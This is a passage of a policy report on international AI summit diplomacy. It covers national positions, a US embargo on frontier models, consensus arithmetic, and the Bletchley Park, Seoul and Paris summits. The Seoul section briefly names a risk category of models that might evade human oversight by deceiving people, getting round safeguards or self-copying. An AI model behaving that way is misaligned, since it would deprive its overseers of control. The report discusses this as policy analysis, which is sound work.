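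The embargo was a fair test of this advice, and it showed that the third step needs amending. A ministry that had split its work between Anthropic and OpenAI would still have depended on one government that could cut off both. To be safe, it needs suppliers under different governments, or a downloaded open-weight model in reserve, which no foreign official can switch off. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so protection against a US cutoff often involves trusting Chinese developers. A reserve model may also be weaker than the one it replaces, which hardly matters for translating forms but may matter a great deal for finding flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker does.

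### India

India wants AI that its people can afford, freedom to choose its own partners, and recognition as the spokesman of the Global South. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the research institute Carnegie India, presents the New Delhi summit as India's chance to lead a "third way" between the major AI powers. India shifted the discussion from how companies should build frontier models to how farmers, clinics and schools could use them. The New Delhi Declaration refers to "secure" and "trustworthy" AI but does not contain the word "safety". However, one of the summit's working groups did propose a shared collection of safety tests for developing countries.

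India's practical policy is close to managed interdependence. The government has concentrated on public digital services that work across the country's 22 languages, rather than trying to build every layer itself. It also aims to have 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, by the end of 2026. Even if every one matched Nvidia's H100, a standard yardstick, that would be about 0.6% of the world total of 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports. One of the Carnegie India essays therefore advises against a "sovereignty moonshot". It recommends that India become hard to replace at particular points in the supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors, and use that position in negotiations.

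That strategy requires good relations with Washington. India has courted American investment and joined Pax Silica in 2026. The embargo strengthened the case of Indians who think the strategy is too risky. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports calls to rely on open-source models and proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year for Indian AI.

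The second of these is awkward, because the obvious open models come from China, India's rival. Perrigo reported that the organisers of the New Delhi summit expelled an Indian university from the exhibition for presenting a Chinese robot dog as an Indian invention. Still, India finds it much easier to agree with China on principles for the Global South than to buy Chinese technology. In July 2025 both governments joined a statement on AI governance by the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes Brazil, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. The statement put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and called for help for developing countries.

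It is unclear how far India speaks for the Global South. Most of the New Delhi Declaration's many supporters were developing countries, but only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the summit's more specific charter on access to AI resources.

### The European Union

The European Union is the only participant with a binding AI law that covers 27 countries. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, including risk assessments for the models that could do the most damage. The EU would like other governments to adopt similar rules, which would spare European companies from competing under stricter ones. It has softened its own approach a little. Singh and colleagues note that in November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act to reduce bureaucracy and give its AI Office central oversight.

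Abroad, the EU prefers existing forums. *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (Council of the European Union, 2026), a progress report from the Commission to ministers, calls the Union a "staunch supporter of an effective multilateral system". The Commission said the EU was taking part constructively in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, counted the better alignment of two older UN processes on digital policy as a success, and did not propose a new body. A summit that tried to set up its own institution alongside the UN's would therefore meet resistance from both Europe and the United States, for nearly opposite reasons.

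The EU also sells technology. The same report describes an "EU Tech Business Offer" that promotes European digital companies abroad. In May 2026 the Commission brought officials from Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Tanzania to Brussels to meet European AI firms and public lenders. The EU also supports a network that links seven supercomputing centres in Europe with seven in Latin America and the Caribbean. The United States and China also offer technology abroad to win sales and goodwill, but on a much larger scale.

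After June the EU added a demand for secure access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that a solution to the security problem should not be "discriminatory against partners" (*US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, republished from Al Jazeera). This puts European negotiators in a difficult position, because they want American companies to accept European rules and keep supplying Europe with their best models, while Washington objects to the rules and can withhold the models. The Commission has so far responded with a package of measures to support European AI, presented in June 2026.

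### Britain and France

The United Kingdom wants summits to deal with security. It declined to endorse the Paris text partly because it thought the text didn't adequately address national security, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also awarded about $1.6 billion in public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, nearly twice the combined total for Germany and France.

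Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that Britain could help make different countries' rules work together. Britain has strong safety research, belongs to Pax Silica, talks to both Washington and Beijing, and reaches many developing countries through the Commonwealth. The suggestion is reasonable, but Britain's emphasis on security limits how far it can take the buyers' side. Because Britain says frontier models are a matter of national security, it has little ground to object when the United States restricts them for that reason, and can ask only for better treatment as an ally.

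France wants investment and a European alternative to American AI. At the Evian meeting, Macron announced that France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed, and he warned that American companies could lose value if Washington switched off access to their models. The head of Mistral, the leading French developer, attended the working lunch. Macron also sought access for Europe in his own talks with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

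Macron told Trump that democracies should share advanced AI among themselves and keep it from authoritarian governments. Sixteen months earlier, in Paris, he had obtained China's endorsement of a text about AI for everyone. Both positions serve France, which needs American models now and as many partners as possible for its alternative to them. But a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask which position France will defend in Geneva.

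### The Gulf states, Brazil, Africa and the small states

The United Arab Emirates has money and energy for data centres, and its policy is to be useful to everyone. It has a Stargate partnership with OpenAI, and it joined the BRICS statement alongside China. Hosting the 2028 summit will also give it a say over the agenda that few buyers have. In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, the economist Abdel-Hameed Nawar of Cairo University argues that Middle Eastern governments should take part early because they can either help draft the standards now or "import rules later". That is his advice rather than any government's policy, but the Emirates are acting on it.

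Brazil chaired BRICS when the group issued its statement, so that text is the best guide to what Brazil wants from other governments. The leaders asked that the UN have a central role and upheld each country's right to regulate AI under its own laws. Brazil's national AI plan also supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. Chatham House sees this as an early form of "compute coalition", in which countries pool machines and experts to depend less on the two AI powers.

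The African Union declared AI a strategic priority in May 2025, and stressed inclusion, funding for start-ups and a narrower digital divide. Price matters more in Africa than in most of these debates. An African "AI factory" initiative that Chatham House describes develops models in African languages and charges in local currencies, because a government that pays in dollars can lose access if its currency falls, even without an embargo. African governments are also writing their own rules. By 2024 those in sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71 measures that require certain data to stay in the country, compared with three in North America.

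Small states that lack chips or a large market can still help draft agreements. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. As Chatham House explains it, governments could keep their own laws but agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible ways of reporting accidents. This is the most practical proposal any of these countries has made. A company in San José could document its product once for several markets, without countries having to settle who governs AI.

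### Six parties and six issues

The table compares the two AI powers with India, the EU, Britain and Brazil, which has a fuller public record on these issues than most developing countries. Each entry names the document or speech it comes from. Where a government has made no clear statement, the entry describes what the government has done. A dash means the documents cited for that party do not settle the issue.

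| Issue | United States | China | India | EU | United Kingdom | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risks | Kratsios in New Delhi: too many "risk-focused obsessions" | 2023 initiative: AI must stay under human control | New Delhi Declaration: "secure" and "trustworthy" AI | AI Act: risk assessments for the most powerful models | Reply to the Paris text: more attention to national security | Bletchley Declaration: warning of catastrophic harm |
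| Access to compute | AI Action Plan: sales of complete American packages | 2023 initiative: an equal right to develop AI | New Delhi charter: wider access to basic AI resources | Commission's 2026 progress report: supercomputers shared with Latin America | Stargate partnership: capacity from an American company | National AI plan: joint research with Latin America and Africa |
| Open models | AI Action Plan: encouragement | Xi in Shanghai: encouragement | New Delhi summit's "Progress" theme: a way to widen access | AI Act: lighter duties for many open-source models | – | – |
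| UN role | Kratsios at the UN: no central control by international bodies | 2025 Action Plan: the main forum | BRICS statement: a central role | Commission's 2026 progress report: support for UN frameworks | Reply to the Paris text: too little clarity on global governance | BRICS statement: a central role |
| Binding rules | Kratsios in New Delhi: no global governance | Ma at the Security Council: standards by consensus | New Delhi Declaration: voluntary measures | AI Act: binding law inside the EU | AI Security Institute: voluntary commitments from companies | BRICS statement: each country's own laws |
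| Sovereignty | Kratsios in New Delhi: owning and using the best technology | 2023 initiative: equal rights whatever the political system | National target: 100,000 processors | June 2026 package: support for European AI | Pax Silica: supplies secured with allies | BRICS statement: the right to regulate at home |

The wording that already suits both the United States and China would also suit the other four states: wider access to AI for developing countries, secure and trustworthy AI with no test for what qualifies, and each state's right to choose its own policy. No state in the table opposes open models, so a mild sentence in favour of them should also be acceptable.

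The United States would block a clause that made the UN the main forum for AI governance. Britain might have doubts but would be unlikely to block the text alone. China would block any promise to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments, the idea Macron put forward in Evian.

The United States objects most loudly to binding rules, but other governments object to them less openly. India has built its diplomacy on voluntary measures, China insists on consensus, and the EU has not asked other states to sign up to its AI Act. If the United States dropped its objection, several governments that now let it object for them would have to state their own objections. A condemnation of export controls would also have more than one opponent. The EU and Britain both belong to Pax Silica, and many European leaders want export controls on China, though not on their own countries.

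India, the EU, Britain and Brazil would all benefit from a promise not to cut off paying foreign customers without notice. Such a clause might help the buyers more than any other, but none of the four summits has produced one. The United States would almost certainly refuse, and China, which has been considering limits on foreign access to its own best models, might quietly welcome the refusal.

### Whether the "middle powers" form a bloc

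Commentators often call Canada, India, the European countries and similar states "middle powers", meaning states with significant influence but no frontier AI industry to match those of the United States and China. If they acted together, they would be a third force at any summit.

The reaction to the embargo is the best evidence that they might. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset" and feared that the United States had begun to use AI as a weapon against its allies. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, urged the leaders in Evian to make sure that democracies produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the first. The EU is trying to link its digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India into one network, starting with technical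 officials. Some of these countries also control things the AI powers need. South Korean companies, for example, are the largest makers of memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory chips, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will fall even further behind Nvidia by 2028.

The same governments' next actions suggest the opposite. Macron held his own talks with Anthropic and sought access for Europe. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the "trusted partners" formula as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. The formula gives every ally a reason to show that it deserves more trust than its neighbours. India, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea attended only some of the discussions in Evian, as guests. The European governments that joined Pax Silica in late June did not wait for the United States to restore access, even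 when they were angriest.

These states also disagree on issues that a summit text has to cover. In Paris, the EU, India and Brazil endorsed the declaration, but Britain did not. The EU regulates by law, while India and Britain rely on voluntary measures. Many of these states compete for the same American data centres. Taiwan, which controls the strongest bottleneck in the AI supply chain, has not been on the participant list of any summit.

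The middle powers are mainly customers with a common complaint. They can support each other on continuity of access, shared computing and compatible technical standards, where no state has to give up a law or a supplier. A summit host cannot expect them to vote together on the role of the UN or on binding rules. The same government may need a different offer for each clause, and Britain and Brazil will want different things in return for signing a text.

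## Deciding who takes part and who signs what: Bletchley Park and Seoul

A host's choice of which governments to invite limits what a summit's final text can contain. A few governments with similar interests can promise each other much more than a group of ninety, which can usually agree to little beyond what its most reluctant member already intended to do. Britain and South Korea, which organised the first two summits, tried to avoid this problem by asking a large group to endorse one text and a smaller group to endorse another.

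### Why a longer list of supporters usually means a weaker text

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the problem in a 1980 book about fisheries negotiations and called it the law of the least ambitious programme. When states can act only by agreement among all significant parties, and judge a proposal only on its merits, their joint action is "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* sets out the assumptions behind this law: every affected state must consent, each state calculates the consequences of what it accepts, and each cares only about its own gains. The first assumption fits an AI summit particularly well, because no vote can bind a government that objects.

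Governments can sometimes escape the law by buying the consent of a reluctant state or its allies. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of European negotiations in the 1980s over limits on pollution from large power stations. Britain wanted the weakest rules. The other governments compensated the states that had sided with Britain until it was isolated and gave way.

Underdal later narrowed the law, arguing that only "pivotal" states, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, took effect even though the United States had repudiated it. A summit host therefore has to work out which governments are pivotal for the text it wants. The countries where companies build frontier models are pivotal to a plan for testing those models. Chile is not, though it matters more for a warning meant to come from the whole world.

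Political scientists describe this as a choice between breadth, the number of members, and depth, how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that the order in which states join affects the result. If the most willing states start a group and admit others later, as they come to accept its terms, the members usually cooperate more deeply than if everyone had negotiated together at the start. Letting states promise different amounts also eases the trade-off, because the reluctant ones no longer set the level for the rest.

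David Victor applied similar reasoning to climate talks in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (2006). A few countries produce most of the world's emissions, so he favoured starting with them. Such a "club" works best if it offers its members something that outsiders don't get. In AI the obvious benefit is access to frontier models, which is roughly what the G7 leaders discussed in Evian. But AI is so concentrated that Victor's reasoning, taken literally, leads to a club of only the United States and China, the hardest pair to bring together.

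Hovi and Sprinz also point out that in a lasting institution that decides by unanimity, a measure stays in force until every member agrees to abolish it, so the member that most wants it can protect it once the others have allowed it. AI summits have no such rule. Each host starts a new text, and a reluctant government can object again.

### The arithmetic of unanimous consent

Suppose that each state has a 98% chance of accepting a clause and that the states decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of states, which is about 57% for the 28 countries at Bletchley Park and about 16% for the 90 on the New Delhi list. To get back to 57% with 90 states, the host would have to make the clause mild enough to cut each state's chance of objecting from 2% to about 0.6%.

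A declaration also has more than one clause. If it has ten, and 28 states judge each clause separately, the chance that no state objects to any of them is only about one in 300. The host's officials therefore spend months sending drafts to other capitals to resolve even small doubts before the leaders arrive.

Governments do not decide independently, and the result depends heavily on how their positions are related. In the table, each state's chance of accepting stays at 98% and only that relationship varies.

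| Number of states | All take the same position | All decide independently | Objections overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 80% |
| 16 | 98% | 72% | 68% |
| 28 | 98% | 57% | 44% |
| 90 | 98% | 16% | 0% |

A large summit can reach agreement more easily when states decide in groups. The members of the European Union agreed on their position on the Paris text beforehand, and many smaller governments follow a neighbour or an ally. If 90 states decided as 15 blocs, each with a 98% chance of accepting, the chance of unanimity would be 74%, compared with 16% if each state decided separately.

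Opposed interests make an objection more likely. In the last column, each state objects to something that the others can accept, so the 2% risks add up, and with 28 states there is a 56% chance that somebody objects. The United States and China have opposed interests on several subjects. For example, a sentence that makes the UN the main forum for AI gains China's support but loses that of the United States. Adding 20 developing countries that want roughly the same thing may therefore reduce a host's chance of agreement less than adding one government that wants the opposite of what another guest wants.

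The 98% figure is only an illustration, and no host can measure it. Governments also react to each other's drafts, and one that objects may decline to sign without blocking the text. The calculation still helps show where the difficulty comes from.

### The dispute over inviting China

Britain's invitation to China was the most controversial decision about who should attend Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, defended it six days before the summit, saying that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" every leading AI power (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

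Many of the critics came from Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to reconsider and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). In the letter, which the South China Morning Post quoted, she argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit. Other lawmakers questioned whether a state the West regards as a military threat belonged in meetings about sensitive technology.

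Truss's argument would have been strong against a treaty but was weaker against a declaration with hardly any duties that China could break. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended China's invitation in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that no global set of principles would be worth much without China's signature, and that leaving China out would not slow its work on AI. He assumed that Britain had obtained American consent before inviting China.

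The lawmakers' worry about sensitive technology was harder to answer, because allies speak less freely about security when a rival is present. Sunak's government responded by dividing the programme.

### Which meetings China joined

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park. On the first day, 1 November 2023, ministers, company executives, researchers and campaigners discussed the risks of frontier AI in round tables. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. The South China Morning Post reported that he called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available on open-source terms. The governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration that day.

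On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of representatives his government called "like-minded". They included US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the heads of the leading AI companies. Sunak's deputy, Oliver Dowden, had said in advance that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions, according to Fortune (2023).

It is less clear what Wu did that day. He was missing from the official photograph and the public handshakes, and a journalist asked Sunak why Sunak had excluded China. But the Chinese science ministry said the next day that Wu had attended a high-level ministerial meeting on the summit's second day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Britain refused to comment. Wu most likely joined a meeting of ministers rather than Sunak's session with the leaders, since CSIS's *The AI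 Seoul Summit* says China was invited only to the ministerial part of each of the first two summits.

The smaller meeting produced its own text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which ten countries, the EU and ten companies supported testing the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their governments said they would invest in the ability to test models, work towards shared methods and ensure that someone other than the developer examined frontier models before and after release. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do some of this work.

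China is not among the governments in that text, and its science ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to it. Even well-placed observers confused the two lists of governments. Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had all signed a commitment to test models before release, when they had endorsed only the declaration. The mistake overstated what the summit had achieved by attributing the smaller group's commitment to the larger group.

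Sunak told reporters that some people had said he should not invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. He did get China's agreement to the declaration, but not on testing, the more demanding subject.

### What the 28 countries and the EU endorsed

The governments at Bletchley Park said frontier AI could cause serious or catastrophic harm if people misused a model on purpose, or if developers failed to keep its behaviour in line with what humans intend. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They said the companies that build the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

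They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report, and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which they accepted might differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

That proviso is one reason the United States and China could both accept the text, since neither had to change its approach at home. The Biden administration relied on companies' voluntary promises and an executive order it had issued that week. China already had strict rules, partly to control political content.

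The warning committed nobody to anything either. The governments affirmed that there was "potential for" catastrophic harm, which even an official who thought such harm very unlikely could accept. They named no model, company or country. China and the United States were also repeating concerns they had recently raised on their own. China had called for AI to stay under human control in an initiative two weeks earlier, and the White House order dealt with models that could threaten national security.

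The drafters avoided putting any one organisation in charge. The governments promised to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", a phrase that appears four times in the UK government's published text. A Chinese official could take this to mean the United Nations, and an American official the G7 or the OECD. The drafters also included a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which suited the United States, and help for developing countries to build skills, which suited China.

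Experts from the two countries might have gone further. Several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement asking for stricter measures than those in the declaration or in Biden's order, according to Fortune, which cited the *Financial Times*.

Participants did discuss bolder ideas. The UK government listed several in its chair's summary:

- putting companies' voluntary promises on a legal footing;
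- treating a powerful model as dangerous until its developer has shown that it is safe;
- testing models early in their training as well as before release;
- setting limits on how often a system may fail or behave unexpectedly.

The participants agreed to return to these subjects at later summits. Underdal's law predicts this outcome fairly well, since the measures that some governments found too ambitious went into a text that needed no one else's consent. But the size of the meeting was not the only obstacle, because even ten allies could have had the disagreement that Martin saw. It was polite but basic, and it divided people who feared human extinction, optimists such as Meta's representatives, and those, like Martin, who thought of AI as a set of manageable security problems.

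### Seoul's two lists

South Korea and Britain called their joint meeting in May 2024 a "mini summit". Leaders and ministers met separately and issued separate texts. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol, who led the leaders' session with Sunak, added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the additions diluted the one thing that had made Bletchley Park different from other AI meetings.

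The same ten countries and the EU backed both the Bletchley Park testing text and the Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text. The group had said in 2023 that it would look to "expand" its cooperation to further countries, but six months later it had no new members.

The leaders called for governments to make their different AI rules work together, and they promised to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". In an annex, they supported cooperation among their AI safety institutes. CSIS considered this cooperation and the growing number of such institutes the summit's two substantive results.

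The ministers' list has 27 countries and the EU. Mexico and New Zealand are new since the Bletchley list, and Brazil, China and Ireland are no longer included. It is unclear from the lists why Brazil and Ireland are missing.

The ministers' text had more signatories than the leaders' text but is more specific on frontier AI, so wider agreement does not always require vaguer language. The leaders mostly supported work already under way, whereas the ministers described particular dangers and gave themselves a task and a date. One explanation is that the ministers' list no longer included China, so the large group was nearly as friendly as the small one. Another is that the words "plan", "ambition" and "recognise our role" let the ministers describe a task in some detail without obliging any particular government to carry it out.

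### China's presence without endorsement

Chinese officials, academics, civil society groups and companies came to Seoul. The UK government said afterwards that it looked forward to continuing the discussions on safety with China. Neither its announcement nor MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) gives a reason why China stayed out of the agreements, so any explanation is a guess. China was not invited to the leaders' session, so its absence from the leaders' list means little. The ministers' text went further than Bletchley Park on outside testing, and it gave a large role to AI safety institutes, which China did not yet have in a comparable form. Either could have put Beijing off, or officials there may not have had time to approve a late draft.

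Whatever the reason, the change had a drawback. The United States and China, the two countries with large frontier AI industries, both joined the governments that warned about frontier AI at Bletchley Park, but only the United States joined those that promised in Seoul to work out when a model becomes too dangerous.

### The promise to set thresholds for severe risk

A threshold is the point at which a model's risks would be severe if its developer took no precautions. To set one, governments would first choose a type of harm, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon. They would then decide how much help from a model would be too much and find tests that measure it. If the tests showed that a model gave too much help, its developer would have to either show that its safeguards brought the risk back down or withhold the model.

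The ministers in Seoul took the first step and left the others to the proposals planned for Paris. They identified models that might help with chemical and biological weapons, and models that might "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. Their statement, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces, also lists things to consider when judging a model, including its abilities, its safeguards and how widely people would use it.

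They did not decide how much help from a model counts as too much, who would run the tests, or what a government would do about a model that failed. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted at the time the lack of specifics. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, said in the same article that it was "vital" to agree internationally on the red lines.

The governments adopted no shared thresholds in Paris. Those that endorsed the Paris text only noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. The New Delhi Declaration contains no thresholds either.

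This happened partly because the governments had made the promise jointly. None had undertaken to write a first proposal, so no single government had failed to deliver when February 2025 came and there was nothing to discuss. The host had also changed, and French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. No secretariat carried the work from one summit to the next, so the thresholds depended on the next host wanting them.

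### What the 16 companies promised and what they did

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government did not endorse the summit's texts.

The companies promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life, set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain how they would stay below them. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised that, before the Paris summit, they would publish safety frameworks describing all this.

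When the deadline passed, six of the 16 had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to a civil society group's tracker. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

Six out of 16 is a poor score for a promise that mainly required companies to write and publish a document, though it is still better than the governments' result on thresholds. Outsiders could check whether each company had kept its promise by looking for a framework on its website on 10 February 2025. Publishing a framework doesn't prove much about safety, because each company chose its own thresholds, and a company under commercial pressure can choose generous ones or revise them later. A count of published frameworks also cannot test the most important promise, which was to hold back a dangerous model.

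The work had some effect beyond the companies. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, the summit commitments gave the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI something to build on. In Europe, at least, part of a voluntary promise made in Seoul became part of the guidance on complying with a binding law.

### The proposal for two tracks

Bletchley Park and Seoul each had a large list and a small one, but no rule for who belonged on which. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, proposed making this arrangement permanent, following a workshop attended by organisers of earlier summits. In July 2026, after the much larger meetings in Paris and New Delhi, Velasco and some of her co-authors argued for it again in an update to the paper. They feared that growing public events would crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

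Track 1 would deal with the safety and governance of the most advanced AI. Governments would qualify through their AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, concentration of experts or experience with regulation. The leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI can serve the public. The host would set the agenda for Track 2, while the members of Track 1 would set their own. Any political declarations would come mainly from Track 1.

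The memo suggests 16 members for Track 1. They are the ten countries and the EU from the small lists at Bletchley Park and Seoul, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

Including China is the proposal's main improvement on what Britain and South Korea did. If a rule on frontier AI leaves out one of the two countries with large frontier industries, the other has a reason to ignore it. But including China also removes much of the advantage of a small group. If the United States and China each had an even chance of accepting a clause and decided independently, any group containing both would have at most a 25% chance of agreeing on it, whether it had 16 members or 90. Reducing the group from 90 to 16 helps with the objections of the 74 states left out, but those have rarely been the main difficulty.

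A small group would be better for work that needs experts and confidentiality, such as comparing test methods or sharing details of a dangerous flaw. It could meet between summits and keep the same people on a subject for several years, which would have given the Seoul thresholds a better chance. The members might achieve more if each government could promise more or less than the others. Ten of them could agree to test models before release while China and India agreed only to report serious accidents, and either could promise more later. This resembles the gradual growth that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended.

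The United States is less likely to accept the plan now than in January 2025, when Velasco and colleagues published the memo. A permanent core group that chooses hosts and approves an agenda looks much like the new institutions that the Trump administration has asked other countries not to create. The plan would also put China in an awkward position by inviting it to join an exclusive club, since it has campaigned against them.

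### Whether the proposal excludes those who bear the consequences

None of the 16 proposed members is in Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Under this plan, they would discuss the benefits of AI while other governments decided what to do about its most serious dangers. Yet a cyberattack or epidemic caused by the misuse of an AI model would affect them too, and they have less money to deal with it.

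Participants at Bletchley Park had already pointed out that developing countries may lack the means to build AI but will "still be significantly impacted" when others deploy it. Martin predicted that Nigeria and Brazil would want a greater say, and said India was well aware of its power as a market. He doubted that most of the world's population would go along with what looked like an Anglo-American discussion.

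Under the plan, the members of Track 1 would also choose the summit's host, and only they could bid. Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit, is not on the suggested list of members, so it could not have bid. This is hard to reconcile with the memo's own advice to favour neutral venues so that the major AI powers will attend.

Velasco and colleagues recognise that the arrangement could look exclusive. They want the criteria for Track 1 reviewed periodically, and they reply that poorer countries already take part in wider discussions elsewhere, notably at the United Nations. This is a fair reply on general principles, but a less satisfactory one on decisions about a particular frontier model, which UN meetings do not make.

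Inviting more participants does not by itself solve the problem, however. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter calling Bletchley Park a "missed opportunity" that large technology companies dominated, nen.press reported. The New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants, yet *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes criticism that companies had captured the event and that civil society groups were physically shut out. A country can also attend and endorse the declaration without having influenced its text.

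The excluded countries most need a way to influence a small group's work and learn its results. A host could send Track 1 drafts to the other governments for comment and reserve some seats for regional representatives. The ten governments in the Bletchley Park testing text already planned to share their test results, where they could do so safely, with other countries "where the frontier AI model will be deployed". Nigerian officials, for example, would learn what the testers had found in a model that their hospitals and banks were about to use, though Nigeria would still have no vote on where a threshold lies.

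## Choosing the subject of the summit: Paris

Britain and South Korea had experimented with whom to invite. France, which held the third summit in February 2025, also broadened the subject, adding jobs, energy, culture and investment to an agenda that had mostly been about the dangers of frontier AI. More governments endorsed the summit's text than at either earlier summit, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse it, though they had endorsed all the earlier texts.

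### Why a wide agenda both helps and hurts

A host can use a wide agenda to arrange trades. Suppose government A would gain 3 points from a clause on safety testing and lose 1 from a clause on aid to poorer countries, and the reverse is true for government B. Neither clause could pass alone, because one government would lose a point by accepting it. If the host puts both clauses in one text, each government gains 2 points overall and both accept.

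Now the host adds a clause on the environment that is worth 1 point to B and minus 3 to A. B still gains from the whole text, but A would now lose a point overall, so it refuses all of it, including the clause on testing that it wanted. The host can drop the new clause, offer A something else, or move the clause into a separate text that only B joins.

Such trades work best when governments exchange things of value, such as money for market access. An AI declaration binds nobody, so a government that bargains for testing gets only a sentence about it. A phrase that a government's supporters dislike can still do it considerable political harm at home. Adding subjects is therefore likely to help the host of an AI summit less than it helps the negotiators of a trade treaty.

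### From safety to five subjects

French officials organised the summit around five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists them and notes that the scope was broader than before.

President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and to attract investors to France. His government announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. He told the audience "Plug, baby, plug", offering French nuclear electricity as an answer to Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill". CSIS judged that having more than 1,000 participants made consensus much harder but helped France attract money, so a host can benefit from a summit even if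 its text disappoints.

Safety specialists had little room on the official programme. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, companies and researchers used hotels around the city to present their work on safety frameworks and new security threats, and the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room.

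### What the statement contains

The governments set six priorities in the text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full:

- wider access to AI, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- innovation without a few companies dominating the market;
- good effects on jobs and growth;
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet";
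- better coordination of international governance.

The governments attached three practical measures to these aims. A group of founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The governments also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs. Observatories gather information, so these two measures didn't commit the governments to act on the findings.

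*Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) describes an early draft in which governments committed themselves to "clear monitoring" of the voluntary promises from Bletchley Park and Seoul. In the final text, they only "note" those promises. The drafters also removed mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes, one of Seoul's few substantive results.

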